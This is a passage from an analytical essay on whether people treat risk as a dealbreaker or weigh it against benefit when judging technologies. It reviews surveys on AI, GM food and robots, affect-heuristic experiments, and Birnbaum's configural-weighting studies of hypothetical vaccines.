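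Risk counted for less in the experts' ratings, where benefit had about three times the weight of risk, compared with about twice the weight among the public. The difference between the two groups' risk weights is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers contacted about 450 people for the expert survey, and the final sample had 119. However, only 57 of these described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while the rest claimed to be well informed or to have basic knowledge.

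Experts may have as many dealbreakers as the public even though they give risk less weight, since a person who gives risk little weight may still reject a technology above some level of risk. The experts' answers may be more useful for finding dealbreakers, because their ratings of risk and benefit were less closely related. Among the public, people who saw more risk in AI saw much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), while among the experts the correlation was only −0.30. The weighted sum of risk and benefit accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in value among experts, against 82 per cent among the public. Part of the remaining variation is surely noise, but something other than average risk and benefit also shaped the experts' overall ratings.

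The weights of risk and benefit differ most in the health study. Participants rated the analogue blood pressure monitor as the least risky technology (−80) and the mRNA vaccine as the most risky (+5). According to the fitted equation, going from the least to the most risky technology lowers value by only about 11 points, while going from the least to the most useful raises it by about 55. Brauner, Offermann and Ziefle therefore recommend that health communicators focus on benefits while remaining open about risks.

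Benefit may dominate because participants hardly distinguished between calling a technology "useful" and calling it "positive". Across the 20 technologies, average benefit and average value correlate at 0.97, so benefit alone accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in value. Adding risk raises the figure by less than two percentage points. The scales sat next to each other in the questionnaire, always in the same order, and the researchers describe the answers as affective evaluations, made without deliberate weighing. Risk might have played a much larger role if participants had been asked whether they would accept the treatment, with its side effects spelled out.

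### High risk seldom meets high benefit

High R-squared values are poor evidence against a veto, as the radiologists and the invented ratings in the previous section showed. The mapping studies also include almost no technologies that could reveal a veto.

Fourteen of the 71 AI scenarios had an average risk above +50, and all fourteen had a negative average benefit. Participants rated AI that administers justice, for example, as very risky (+65) and of little use (−26). According to the equation, a scenario with a risk of +50 would need a benefit of a little over +30 to reach a neutral value. Only three scenarios had a benefit that high: AI that carries out medical diagnoses, promotes innovation or improves health. None of these had a risk above +21. The equation predicts that a large benefit would compensate for a high risk, but no scenario in the survey had both.

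The riskiest scenario with a positive value was the self-driving car, with a risk of +36, a benefit of +22 and a value of +4. All 39 scenarios with a higher risk had a negative value. This pattern could reflect either a strict veto by the German public on any use of AI with a risk above about +36 or an ordinary weighing of risk against benefit. None of the 39 had a benefit above +14, and the fitted equation, which contains no cut-off, also predicts a negative value for every one of them.

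The ratings provide some evidence on whether high risk weakens the influence of benefit. Participants gave almost the same risk rating to AI that "decides about our death" (+50.5) and AI that "independently writes news" (+50.3), but they rated the news-writing AI much higher on benefit (−4 against −43) and value (−23 against −51). The 39-point difference in benefit went with a 28-point difference in value, about what the equation predicts. The two scenarios differ in many other ways, but if high risk made people stop caring about benefit, we would expect a smaller difference in value. Both values are still well below neutral, so a soft cut-off remains possible.

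The equation fits one scenario in the Chinese sample badly. Participants gave AI that determines warfare a risk of +37 and a benefit of +22, an unusual combination. The equation for that sample predicts a value of about +4, but the actual value was −33. Perhaps these participants agreed that AI would be useful in war but still objected to it, as someone with a dealbreaker would. However, with 60 participants rating 15 scenarios each, only about a dozen people rated this one, and a few unusual answers could have produced the gap. Asking a larger sample about more scenarios that people consider both risky and beneficial could help show which explanation is right.

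In the health study, the mRNA vaccine was the only one of the 20 technologies rated as risky, and it was just five points past neutral. It also had the lowest benefit rating (+24), but its overall value was still positive (+18), as was that of every other technology. The researchers had deliberately chosen well-known technologies so that ordinary people could judge them, and medical technologies that patients reject as too dangerous seldom become well known. The survey can't show what makes people refuse a technology, because the average participant approved of all 20.

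The choice of items matters in the AI surveys too. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that a biased selection of statements could produce misleading correlations. Their list includes many outcomes that nobody would want, such as AI "is misused by criminals" and AI "destroys humanity". These items fall at the high-risk, low-benefit end and help make the relation between risk, benefit and value look linear. They are also odd items for a study of trade-offs, because they describe harms with no benefit in return.

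### From averages to people

Averaging partly explains why no scenario combines high risk with high benefit. Individual ratings in the large German survey varied widely, with a standard deviation of 56 points for risk and 59 for benefit, so some participants must have rated a scenario as both very risky and very useful even though the average participant did not. With 1,100 people rating 15 scenarios each, the survey produced about 16,500 sets of ratings, which Brauner and colleagues have made public. An analyst could select the sets with high risk and high benefit and count how many have a negative rating for overall value. The published regressions do not use this information because they were fitted to averaged ratings.

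The comparison between experts and the public treats people as the units of analysis, but it also averages each person's ratings of the 15 scenarios into one score for risk, one for benefit and one for value. Suppose a woman would never accept AI that monitors her private life but is delighted by AI that diagnoses illness. Her averages will make her look like someone with moderate views on everything. The regression can show that people who see more risk in AI overall tend to like it less, but not whether any of them would reject a particular use whatever its benefits.

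Surveys that test for an interaction at the level of individuals avoid some of these problems, and their results do not suggest a veto. In a survey on the ethics of AI in the UK and the Arab Gulf, positive change eased people's concern most in high-risk scenarios. If high risk weakened the effect of benefits, positive change would have eased concern least in those scenarios. However, concern about low-risk scenarios starts closer to the bottom of the rating scale and has less room to fall, which may account for some of the difference. A person can also become much less worried about a dangerous system and still want a government to ban it, so a fall in concern does not show that people accept the technology.

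A survey on telemedicine found no statistically significant interaction (p = 0.125), but it tested the role of technical barriers rather than risk. Even for barriers, there could be an interaction too small for the study to detect. Surveys are particularly bad at detecting interactions because multiplying two noisy ratings compounds the noise. If 70 per cent of the variation in each rating is genuine and the two ratings are unrelated, only about half of the variation in their product is genuine. The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit also leaves few people in the high-risk, high-benefit group, whose answers matter most.

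A single rating of risk also doesn't show what a person is afraid of. Someone who calls AI in the courts risky may be thinking of errors that lead to wrongful convictions, of discrimination, or of a judge without empathy. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, and therefore asked 488 Germans to describe the risks and benefits they saw and to explain how they weighed them. Two people might choose the same point on a scale from "low risk" to "high risk" when only one of them has a concern that is a dealbreaker. Someone who objects to errors may eventually accept the system if its developer reduces them, but someone who wants a human being to listen to her case would reject even a system that never made a mistake.

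### When benefit is what's missing

The mapping studies suggest that people's opinions of a technology depend mainly on whether they see a use for it. George Gaskell and colleagues made a stronger version of this argument in their 2004 paper *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception*. Using interviews and the Eurobarometer, a survey of public opinion across the European Union, they argued that the absence of benefits explained Europeans' opposition to genetically modified food better than the perception of risk did. Many scientists and officials thought that Europeans opposed GM food because they overestimated its dangers, and that trustworthy information about risk would win them over. Gaskell and colleagues pointed out that this strategy takes the benefits for granted.

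Gaskell and colleagues did not think that everyone judged GM food in the same way. Some respondents saw both risks and benefits and may have traded one against the other. Others seemed to decide based on benefit, and the researchers proposed that these people were following a lexicographic rule, with benefit considered first. A person following this rule rejects GM food if she sees no benefit in it, and how risky she thinks it is makes little difference.

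This is also non-compensatory judgement, but the dealbreaker is a lack of benefit, which no amount of safety makes up for. The talking thermostat in the first section failed a conjunctive rule in the same way, because it was not useful enough. Someone who judges like this may tell an interviewer that GM food is dangerous, and sincerely believe it, although the danger is not why she rejects it. A researcher would therefore be wrong to count her among people with a risk dealbreaker. A campaign to reassure her about safety would not change her mind, but a GM food she wanted might.

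An ordinary weighted sum can also explain much of this pattern. If a shopper sees no benefit in a GM tomato, the benefit term is zero, so even a slight perceived risk makes the total negative and she rejects the tomato without needing a lexicographic rule. If people who see no benefit use a weighted sum, those who see great danger should oppose GM food much more strongly than those who see only a little, whereas the two groups should oppose it about equally if they decide on benefit alone. Gaskell and colleagues' conclusion that risk mattered little to these respondents favours the benefit-only account. But a survey that records only support or opposition would miss most of the difference, since both groups would be opposed in either case.

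The confusion between risk and benefit raises a harder problem for the argument. A person who objects to GM food on principle, or fears it too much to consider eating it, may say it has no benefits for the same reason that the man in the earlier example called an AI judge useless. The survey would then show that opponents see no benefits, even if their fear or principle came first. The Eurobarometer interviewed people only once, so it can't establish which came first. To find out, a researcher would have to give people a reason to see more benefit in GM food, such as a crop that prevents a disease they worry about, and check whether those who had called it useless changed their minds.

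## Experiments that change what people read about a technology

Experimenters give people new information about a technology and record which of their ratings change, to find out which judgements drive the others. Many of these experiments test the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both a technology's risks and its benefits from their overall feeling about it.

Finucane and colleagues proposed this shortcut to explain the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The relation puzzled them because they expected actual risk and benefit to be positively correlated, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

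### Hurried judgements

In the first experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. Of these students, 28 had 5.2 seconds for each rating, timed by a clock on the screen, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit. Consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing pros and cons, so the researchers predicted that the hurried students would rely on feeling more and show a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

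The results were in that direction. Across the hurried students, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.37, compared with −0.12 across the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and +0.07.

This is fairly weak evidence. When the researchers calculated a separate correlation for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The hurried group was also only a little faster, spending about 4.4 seconds on each rating compared with about 5.5 in the other group, so few people in either group can have deliberated much.

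### News about risk changes perceived benefit

In the second experiment, which bears more directly on dealbreakers, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text on each technology, covering only its risks or only its benefits, and rated all three again. For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors but mentioned no advantages of nuclear electricity.

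Students who read that text lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61, as expected. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had learned nothing about its benefits.

Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the direction predicted by the affect heuristic in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

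In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment using the original texts with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each kind of text changed the rating of the attribute it did not mention.

| Text describes | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls by 1.01 points |
| Low risk | Benefit rises by 0.74 points |
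| High benefit | Risk falls by 0.62 points |
| Low benefit | Risk falls by 0.14 points |

Three of the four results match the original theory, but learning that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it more dangerous. The texts about low benefit did lower the benefit ratings, so participants had not ignored them. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may provoke stronger feelings than information about benefit. Alternatively, people may know that useless things are seldom allowed to be very dangerous.

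Bad news about a technology's safety can lead people to call it both dangerous and useless, whereas bad news about its usefulness seems to lead them only to call it useless. This asymmetry matters for interpreting surveys in which opponents give both answers. Good news about usefulness can still make a technology seem safer, so a GM crop that prevented a disease might reassure some people without any new evidence on safety.

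### Feeling or inference

Benefit ratings may change for reasons other than feeling. A student who reads that nuclear plants can fail in unpredictable ways may reasonably conclude that the plants are a less dependable source of electricity. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. They also suggest that some people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad", and "beneficial" to mean little more than "good".

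Researchers can rule out such inferences by keeping the information the same and changing only how people receive it. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language modality influences risk perception*, did this in three experiments with 984 participants. Some people read about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a wireless charging mat, while others heard a recording of the same descriptions. In the first experiment, listeners rated the risks lower than readers did (an average of 5.21 out of 9, compared with 5.57) and the benefits higher (7.58, compared with 7.19).

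The two groups had the same facts, so listeners could not have inferred extra benefits from better news about safety. In the second and third experiments, Geipel and colleagues also measured how people felt about the technologies by asking whether they liked them, thought them good and had a favourable opinion of them. Listeners felt more positive, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in ratings. However, these questions may capture a considered judgement as well as a feeling. The effect was small, and it disappeared for nuclear energy, pesticides and GM food, about which people already had opinions.

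People who rate both risk and benefit may try to make their answers consistent, which is another possible explanation for the inverse relation. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* with 575 Swedish adults and 64 activities. One group rated only risk, another rated only benefit, and a third rated both. The activities' average risk and benefit ratings correlated at −0.86 when they came from separate groups and −0.85 when they came from the same people. The inverse relation can therefore appear without asking the same people both questions, so the use of separate groups cannot by itself explain why the repeat of the 1978 risk survey found none.

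The choice of activities may explain more. The Swedish list included taking ecstasy and having an affair as well as reading a book and playing chess. Most people would say that ecstasy is more dangerous than a book and does less good, and they may be right, so a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit across such a list does not require a mental shortcut. However, Skagerlund and colleagues found in a second study that the strength of the relation was tied to people's cognitive reflection, which is their ability to notice and override a wrong intuition. This fits the idea that feeling plays some part.

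The shortcut also appears to affect judgements of new products, which people have had little chance to form views about. In three studies, King and Slovic (2014, *The Affect Heuristic In Early Judgments of Product Innovations*) found that risk and benefit ratings were inversely related and matched people's overall evaluations. The more extreme the evaluation, the further apart the two ratings were. People who object most strongly to a technology are therefore especially unlikely to rate it both dangerous and useful.

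### A fall in benefit that looks like a veto

These experiments show how reading about a vivid risk can lower people's opinion of a technology by more than the rise in perceived risk alone, because they also see less benefit in it. Suppose the factory worker rates a robot's risk at 5 and its benefit at 8. She subtracts risk from benefit, so the robot scores +3 and she accepts it. She then reads about a colleague's crushed hand. Her risk rating rises to 7 and her benefit rating falls to 6, so the score drops to −1. The higher risk rating alone would have left it at +1.

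Her risk rating has risen by two points and the overall score has fallen by four. A researcher who ignored the change in perceived benefit would conclude that she gives risk twice as much weight as she does. But she is still trading risk against benefit. If a week's trial convinces her that the benefit was 8 after all, the score rises to +1 and she accepts the robot, although she still rates its risk at 7.

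Her refusal would be even easier to mistake for a veto if the researcher measured benefit by what the company promised. The company might promise to double the robot's output, and then to triple it. If fear makes her doubt each promise, her perceived benefit stays at 6 and she refuses every time. A graph of her answers against the promised output would be flat and below the acceptance point, as it would be for someone with a strict cut-off. Unlike that person, she would accept the robot if she believed the promises.

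Asking her how beneficial she now considers the robot would help but would not be conclusive, because people with a genuine veto, like the man who rejected AI judges, may also call a technology useless. A better check would be to let people experience a benefit for themselves and see whether they still refuse the technology.

In the experiments, the high-risk texts lowered perceived benefit by about one point in ten, far too little to eliminate it. At least some of that drop may have been a reasonable inference. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendic and colleagues asked whether people would accept the technologies, so their results can't show how often such a drop leads people to refuse one.

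### Good and bad news about robots

In a study of collaborative robots published in February 2026, Brauner and colleagues examined whether news changes how people combine risk and benefit. They concluded that negative news often turns risk into a "dealbreaker", which is one of the most direct claims of non-compensatory judgement in research on technology acceptance.

The researchers recruited people through an online panel to match the German working population in age and gender. After they removed those who rushed or failed attention checks, 1,151 participants remained. Each read one short newspaper article, either positive (573 people) or negative (578 people), about how industrial robots affect jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. The positive safety article reported that robots could reduce severe injuries by 30 per cent, while the negative one reported that they could increase them by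 30 per cent. The articles on jobs and autonomy also made opposing claims.

Researchers call this emphasis framing. In the better-known equivalence framing, people read the same fact in different words, for example that a treatment will save 40 of 50 patients or that 10 of the 50 will die. In the robot study, the two groups read different claims, so a participant who became more worried after reading that injuries would rise may have been responding to the claim itself rather than to its presentation.

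Participants described the positive and negative articles very differently, especially when asked how frightening or reassuring the articles were. They then rated collaborative robots in general on the three short scales for risk, benefit and value. On a 0 to 100 scale, value averaged 60.0 after a positive article and 56.8 after a negative one, while benefit averaged 64.8 and 62.8. The differences are small, as one might expect from a single short article.

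Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation with a product term to each group.

| | After positive articles | After negative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.009 | −0.091 |
| Perceived risk | −0.518 | −0.687 |
| Perceived benefit | +0.445 | +0.630 |
| Risk × benefit | +0.006 (p = .941) | −0.324 (p = .009) |
| R-squared | 0.715 | 0.583 |

Among people who read positive articles, the product term is practically zero, so the effects of risk and benefit add up. Among those who read negative articles, it is negative, which would normally mean that benefit counts for less as risk rises. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other does not establish that the groups differ, so the researchers compared the two product terms in a three-way interaction. The difference was 0.330 (p = .023), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.61, so it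 could be large or almost negligible.

Brauner and colleagues suggest that people change how they judge a technology depending on the news they read. In their interpretation, people who read good news tend to judge quickly and let benefits offset risks, while people who read bad news think harder and find the benefits less appealing because of the possible harm. They conclude that communicators in fields such as healthcare, aviation and nuclear energy should present benefits as part of safety instead of as a separate advantage.

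### Scores that seem to measure safety

The paper's own figures suggest that this interpretation rests on a mix-up between risk and safety. Two of the three statements on the "perceived risks" scale say that the robots are safe, and the third says that they pose significant risks. A researcher has to reverse the answers to the first two to measure risk, or the answers to the third to measure safety.

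The average answers to each statement, on a scale from 1 to 7, make it possible to check which was done.

| Statement | After positive articles | After negative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the robots are safe | 4.44 | 4.20 |
| The robots minimise risks and ensure safety | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| Interaction with the robots harbours significant risks | 3.01 | 3.37 |

If we reverse only the third statement, the three statements average 4.68 after positive articles and 4.35 after negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, these are safety scores of 61.4 and 55.9. They nearly match the averages that Brauner and colleagues report for perceived risk, 61.4 and 55.8. Scoring the answers as risk would have given 38.6 and 44.1.

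This also explains why the researchers write that participants perceived more risk after reading negative articles, yet report a lower average for that group than for the other. The averages make sense if they measure perceived safety rather than risk.

The regressions contain similar clues, because both negative coefficients for perceived risk appear beside positive t-statistics, 8.131 after positive articles and 7.683 after negative ones. A t-statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error, so the two should always have the same sign.

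In the regression that combines both groups, the coefficient of perceived risk after negative articles is +0.687 instead of −0.687. Adding the difference between the groups, −0.169, gives 0.518, which is exactly the size of the coefficient reported for the positive group. Adding it to −0.687 would give −0.856, which matches no figure in the paper.

A regression of this kind always reproduces the average outcome of the people it describes, apart from rounding. As a further test, we can therefore put each group's average scores into its equation and see whether the predicted value of the robots is close to the actual average. The match won't be perfect if the equation has a product term, because the average of a product differs slightly from the product of the averages.

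| Average value, from 0 to 100 | After positive articles | After negative articles |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the researchers | 60.0 | 56.8 |
| Predicted if the scores measure safety | 60.0 | 57.4 |
| Predicted with the printed signs and printed averages | −3.6 | −19.2 |
| Predicted with the printed signs and answers rescored as risk | 8.1 | −8.9 |

Treating the scores as safety reproduces the reported averages almost exactly. A small gap remains for the group that read negative articles, but it would close if people who thought the robots were safer also thought they were more useful, which is likely. With the signs as printed, the average value that this group gave the robots would be below the bottom of the scale.

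In a separate analysis, Brauner and colleagues report negative coefficients for the effect of trust in robots on perceived risk, and say that people with more trust perceived less risk. This one result fits the original label better, because a risk score should fall as trust rises. Perhaps they scored the answers differently in that analysis, or changed the sign to match the label.

The most likely explanation, inferred from the printed figures, is that the main equations used safety scores and someone then put a minus sign in front of the coefficient for "perceived risks" without adjusting the rest of the equation. The university's record for the paper by Brauner and colleagues, last modified on 10 March 2026, lists it as a preprint and shows no correction. The researchers have deposited their data and analysis code in a public archive, so checking how they scored the three statements should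 show whether this explanation is correct.

### The equation with risk put back in

If the scores measure safety, the equation for people who read negative articles is

V = −0.091 + 0.687S + 0.630B − 0.324SB

where S is perceived safety and all the scores run from 0 to 1. The negative product term now means that usefulness adds less to a robot's value when people already consider it safe. In their results section, Brauner and colleagues suggest a pattern of diminishing returns, in which one factor matters less when the other is already high. That describes this equation well.

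To express the equation in terms of risk, we replace S with 1 − R:

V = 0.596 − 0.687R + 0.306B + 0.324RB

Recoding safety as risk always reverses the sign of the product term and changes the coefficient of benefit. Going from the lowest to the highest benefit adds about 31 points out of 100 to the value of a robot with the lowest risk, and about 63 points to the value of one with the highest risk. Benefit therefore counts for more when perceived risk is high, the opposite of what the paper concludes.

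Few participants can have given such extreme ratings. Among those who read negative articles, most risk scores fell between about 27 and 61. Over that range, the value added by each extra point of benefit rises modestly, from 0.39 to 0.50. This rise might also depend on how people use the rating scale, because the equation's lines for high and low risk do not cross.

In the recoded equation, risk and benefit also no longer appear to count for more after negative articles. Brauner and colleagues report that both had stronger effects in the negative group, but the coefficients they compare apply only to a robot with the lowest possible score on the other scale. When perceived risk is average, each point of benefit adds about 0.45 points of value in both groups. When perceived benefit is average, each point of risk subtracts 0.48 points after negative articles and 0.52 after positive ones.

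If the printed signs are right, however, the effect of benefit falls from 0.630 at the lowest risk to 0.630 − 0.324 = 0.306 at the highest. This would be a weakening interaction, in which benefit loses about half of its influence but still counts. Brauner and colleagues offer the interaction as evidence of a dealbreaker, but it would not establish one under either reading.

The researchers did not ask participants whether they would accept a robot. The equation based on safety scores gives a robot with the highest risk and the highest benefit a value of about 54, just above the middle of the scale, which could mean acceptance or refusal. Each participant gave only one set of ratings, so the study also can't rule out that a minority would reject a risky robot whatever its benefits.

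The correction would matter to a company using the paper to decide what to tell workers who had read alarming news. From the printed result, it might conclude that telling them about lighter work and higher output was largely futile while they were afraid. The recoded equation doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that talking about benefits would work either. Brauner and colleagues randomly assigned the articles, but participants formed their own views of risk and benefit, and those who saw the robots as dangerous may have differed from the rest in many other ways. To find out whether danger itself changes how much people care about benefits, an experimenter has to vary danger and benefits separately.

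## Experiments that vary risk and benefit independently

Experimenters can vary danger and benefit separately by describing imaginary products. In a factorial experiment, the researcher chooses several levels of each attribute and shows people every combination, including ones that are rare in real life. None of the 71 AI scenarios in the German survey struck the average participant as both very risky and very useful. Crossing four levels of danger with five levels of usefulness guarantees a product described as both. It also removes any correlation between danger and usefulness in the descriptions, so their effects on people's answers are easy to separate.

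### 119 imaginary vaccines

In the autumn of 2020, before the United States had authorised any Covid-19 vaccine, Birnbaum asked 104 students at California State University, Fullerton, how likely they would be to take each of 119 vaccines. The descriptions varied the price, side effects and effectiveness.

| Attribute | Levels, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Price | $20; $400; $10,000 |
| Worst side effect in trials | 5% had sore arms; 10% had fevers and headaches for two weeks; 5% had kidney damage; 1% had heart attacks |
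| Vaccinated people who still got sick | 10%; 20%; 30%; 40%; 50% |

Sixty descriptions covered every combination of the three attributes. Another 47 left out one attribute, and 12 gave only one. The incomplete descriptions allowed Birnbaum to test whether people add or average what they read. If they add, replacing sore arms with heart attacks should lower their intention by the same amount whatever else the description mentions. If they average, the change should matter less when the description gives more attributes, just as one exam counts for less in an average of three than in an average of two.

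The averaging model is

J = (w₀s₀ + wₚp + wᵣr + wₑe) / (w₀ + wₚ + wᵣ + wₑ)

J is the person's intention to take the vaccine. The scale values p, r and e measure how attractive she finds the price, the side effects and the effectiveness. Mild side effects have a high r and heart attacks a low one, so r measures safety rather than risk. Each w is a weight. The term w₀s₀ represents her impression before she has read anything. When a description omits an attribute, its weight disappears from the top and bottom of the fraction.

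The students mostly averaged the three attributes. For 88 of the 104 students, price had a larger effect on its own than alongside the other two attributes. The same was true of side effects for 86 students and of effectiveness for 87. Under an additive model, only about half of the students should have shown each difference.

When people average what they are told about a technology, mentioning a minor advantage can lower their overall rating. If a company says that its robot doubles output, adding that it is also slightly quieter than the old machine may lower the robot's rating.

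Averaging alone does not produce a weakening interaction, because when a description gives all three attributes, the denominator is constant and each attribute again adds an amount that does not depend on the others. Birnbaum's results contradicted this too. On his graphs, the lines for different levels of side effects spread apart as effectiveness rose, and every other pair of attributes showed the same pattern.

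He therefore turned to configural weighting, in which an attribute's weight depends on how it ranks among the others in the same description. The model adds one term to the average:

J = average + ω × (highest scale value − lowest scale value)

If ω is negative, the worst attribute gains weight and the best attribute loses the same amount. Birnbaum estimated ω at −0.21. The ordinary weights were 0.38 for effectiveness, 0.27 for side effects, 0.21 for price and 0.15 for the initial impression. Effectiveness therefore has a weight of 0.59 when it is a vaccine's worst attribute, 0.38 when it ranks in the middle and 0.17 when it is the best.

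In separate fits for each student, ω was clearly negative for 83 of the 104. Constant weights should have produced roughly equal numbers of positive and negative values.

### What effectiveness adds when side effects are severe

We can use Birnbaum's estimates to calculate how much effectiveness matters at each level of risk. Take a $20 vaccine that causes heart attacks in 1 per cent of people and leaves 10 per cent unprotected. The scale values are 9.36 for the price, 1.42 for the side effects, 10.88 for the effectiveness and 5.84 for the initial impression. Multiplying each by its weight and adding gives 7.36. (The rounded weights add up to 1.01, which this calculation treats as 1.) We then subtract 0.21 times the gap between the best and worst attributes. The gap is 9.46, so the predicted intention is 7.36 − 1.99 = 5.37.

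The table gives the predictions for the cheapest vaccines. Birnbaum's graphs run from 1 to 11, which puts the midpoint at 6.

| Side effects | 50% still get sick | 10% still get sick | Gain from effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore arms | 4.49 | 8.94 | 4.45 |
| Fevers and headaches | 4.11 | 8.27 | 4.16 |
| Kidney damage | 2.87 | 6.07 | 3.20 |
| Heart attacks | 2.34 | 5.37 | 3.03 |

Going from the least to the most effective vaccine adds about 4.5 points when the worst side effect is a sore arm and about 3.0 when it is a heart attack. In the first case, effectiveness is the vaccine's weakest point over most of that range, so it gets the extra weight. In the second, the side effects are the weakest point throughout, so effectiveness never does. The real difference may be somewhat larger than the one in the table, because at this price the students' answers spread apart even more than the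 model predicted.

In this interaction, higher risk weakens the effect of benefit, but about two thirds of that effect remains at the highest risk, and benefit can still make up for a great deal of risk. The predictions imply that students would rather take a highly effective vaccine that causes a few heart attacks (5.37) than one that causes only sore arms but leaves half of people to fall ill (4.49).

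Whether the heart attacks also amount to a veto depends on the rating at which a student would accept the vaccine. Greater effectiveness can persuade a student who accepts at 5 or above but not one who needs a 6, at least according to the equation. Even if price and effectiveness both had a scale value of 11, the top of the graph, the prediction for a vaccine that causes heart attacks would be only 5.7. Birnbaum didn't ask the students for a yes or no, so his results don't show what rating they would have required.

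The averages may also hide some students who answered "very very unlikely" whenever the side effects included heart attacks. The individual estimates of ω show that most students gave extra weight to the worst attribute, but not how many rejected every vaccine with a severe side effect. Birnbaum published the data with the paper, so an analyst could count these students. They are most likely to be among the 18 who gave side effects the most weight; another 65 gave the most weight to effectiveness, and 21 to price.

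Low effectiveness also reduces the gain from making a product safer, much as high risk reduces the gain from making it more useful. Replacing heart attacks with sore arms adds about 3.6 points to the most effective vaccine but only about 2.1 to the least effective one.

The students earned course credit for saying what they would do about hypothetical vaccines, so their answers may differ from real decisions, and other people may weigh the attributes differently. Birnbaum notes that what counts as a good price or a high risk probably depends on what else is available. Seeing vaccines priced at $10,000 may have made $20 seem cheap. The government soon provided the real vaccines free, so price no longer mattered.

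The students may also have doubted the stated effectiveness of vaccines with worse side effects. The model assumes that a given level of effectiveness is equally attractive whatever side effects are listed beside it, but in the experiments on the affect heuristic, bad news about risk lowered perceived benefit. Birnbaum did not ask how effective the students thought each vaccine would be, so disbelief may account for part of the interaction.

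### Is the rating scale responsible?

As with any interaction in which one factor weakens the effect of another, the lines might spread because of how people use the rating scale. The vaccine study does not rule this out, but Birnbaum had examined the same question decades earlier using descriptions of people.

Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, found that a suitable rescaling could remove most of the interaction between the two traits in each description. He tried different rating scales, and also replaced the scale with a list of 22 pairs of equally likeable adjectives. For each person described, 50 students picked the pair that seemed as likeable as that person. They tended to match someone with one very good and one very bad trait to a pair of unfavourable traits, and the plotted lines again spread apart, indicating that the traits still interacted.

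Another experiment tested whether the rating scale was distorting the results. Ninety students used a nine-point scale in two tasks with the same adjectives. In one task, they rated how much they would like a person with two of the traits. In the other, they imagined two people with one trait each and rated how much more they would like one than the other. A distorted scale should have made the lines non-parallel in both tasks. The lines spread apart for the combined traits but stayed nearly parallel for the differences, so distortion could explain the results only if it affected one task and not the other.

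Birnbaum then asked 195 students to compare people who each had two traits. Replacing "obnoxious" with "understanding" made about twice as much difference for a loyal person as for a malicious one. Of the students, 170 mostly gave answers that fitted this pattern, and only 12 mostly gave answers that went the other way. The test depends only on the order of the students' answers, so stretching the scale cannot explain the result.

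People also offer less to improve one prize in a gamble when the other prize is low. In a 1997 experiment that Birnbaum describes in the vaccine paper, people said how much they would pay to exchange one gamble for another. Each gamble had two equally likely prizes. On average, they would pay $54.81 to raise one prize from $8 to $92 if the other prize was $100, but only $26.81 if the other prize was $6.

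None of these experiments involved vaccines, so the case that the vaccine interaction is genuine rests on analogy. The analogy is fairly strong because the same pattern appeared with different response formats and quite different things to judge.

### Buyers and sellers

If people give the worst attribute extra weight because of how they approach a decision, changing their approach should change that weight. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tested this by having 60 students value used cars from three points of view, judging the highest price a buyer should pay, the lowest price a seller should accept, and the fair price. For each car, the students usually saw two estimates of its value from people who had inspected it.

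| Point of view | Configural weight, ω | Students showing the main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −0.194 | 58 of 60, lines spread apart |
| Neutral | −0.066 | 48 of 60, lines spread apart |
| Seller | +0.055 | 40 of 60, lines came together |

As buyers, the students gave extra weight to the lower estimate, so a high estimate raised the price less when the other one was low. As sellers, they gave slightly more weight to the higher estimate. The same students read the same information and answered in dollars each time, so a fixed distortion in how people use numbers would have produced the same pattern from every point of view.

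Champagne and Stevenson found a similar reversal in 1994, when they asked people to judge employees' performance. When people were deciding whether to reward an employee, poor work on one part of the job reduced the influence of the other parts. When they were deciding whether to punish an employee, good work on one part reduced the influence of the others. By Birnbaum's account, an employee can miss a reward because of one failing and avoid punishment because of one success.

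The reversal matters when researchers ask different people about the same technology. A factory worker deciding whether to accept a robot is in the buyer's position, and a manager trying to get the robot approved is closer to the seller's. Even if they agreed on every fact about the robot's dangers and benefits, the worker's judgement might still depend more on the dangers. But the effect among sellers was small, and neither study was about technology.

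### From extra weight to a veto

Configural weighting can produce anything from ordinary averaging to a complete veto. Suppose only two attributes count, each with a weight of 0.5. If the configural weight ω is zero, the person takes a plain average. If ω is −0.5, the worse attribute has a weight of 1 and the better attribute has a weight of 0. Birnbaum calls this a minimum model because the worse attribute alone determines the rating. As long as risk is a robot's worse attribute, making the robot more useful won't raise its rating. Someone who follows this model and accepts only options above a certain score is using a conjunctive rule with the same cut-off for both attributes.

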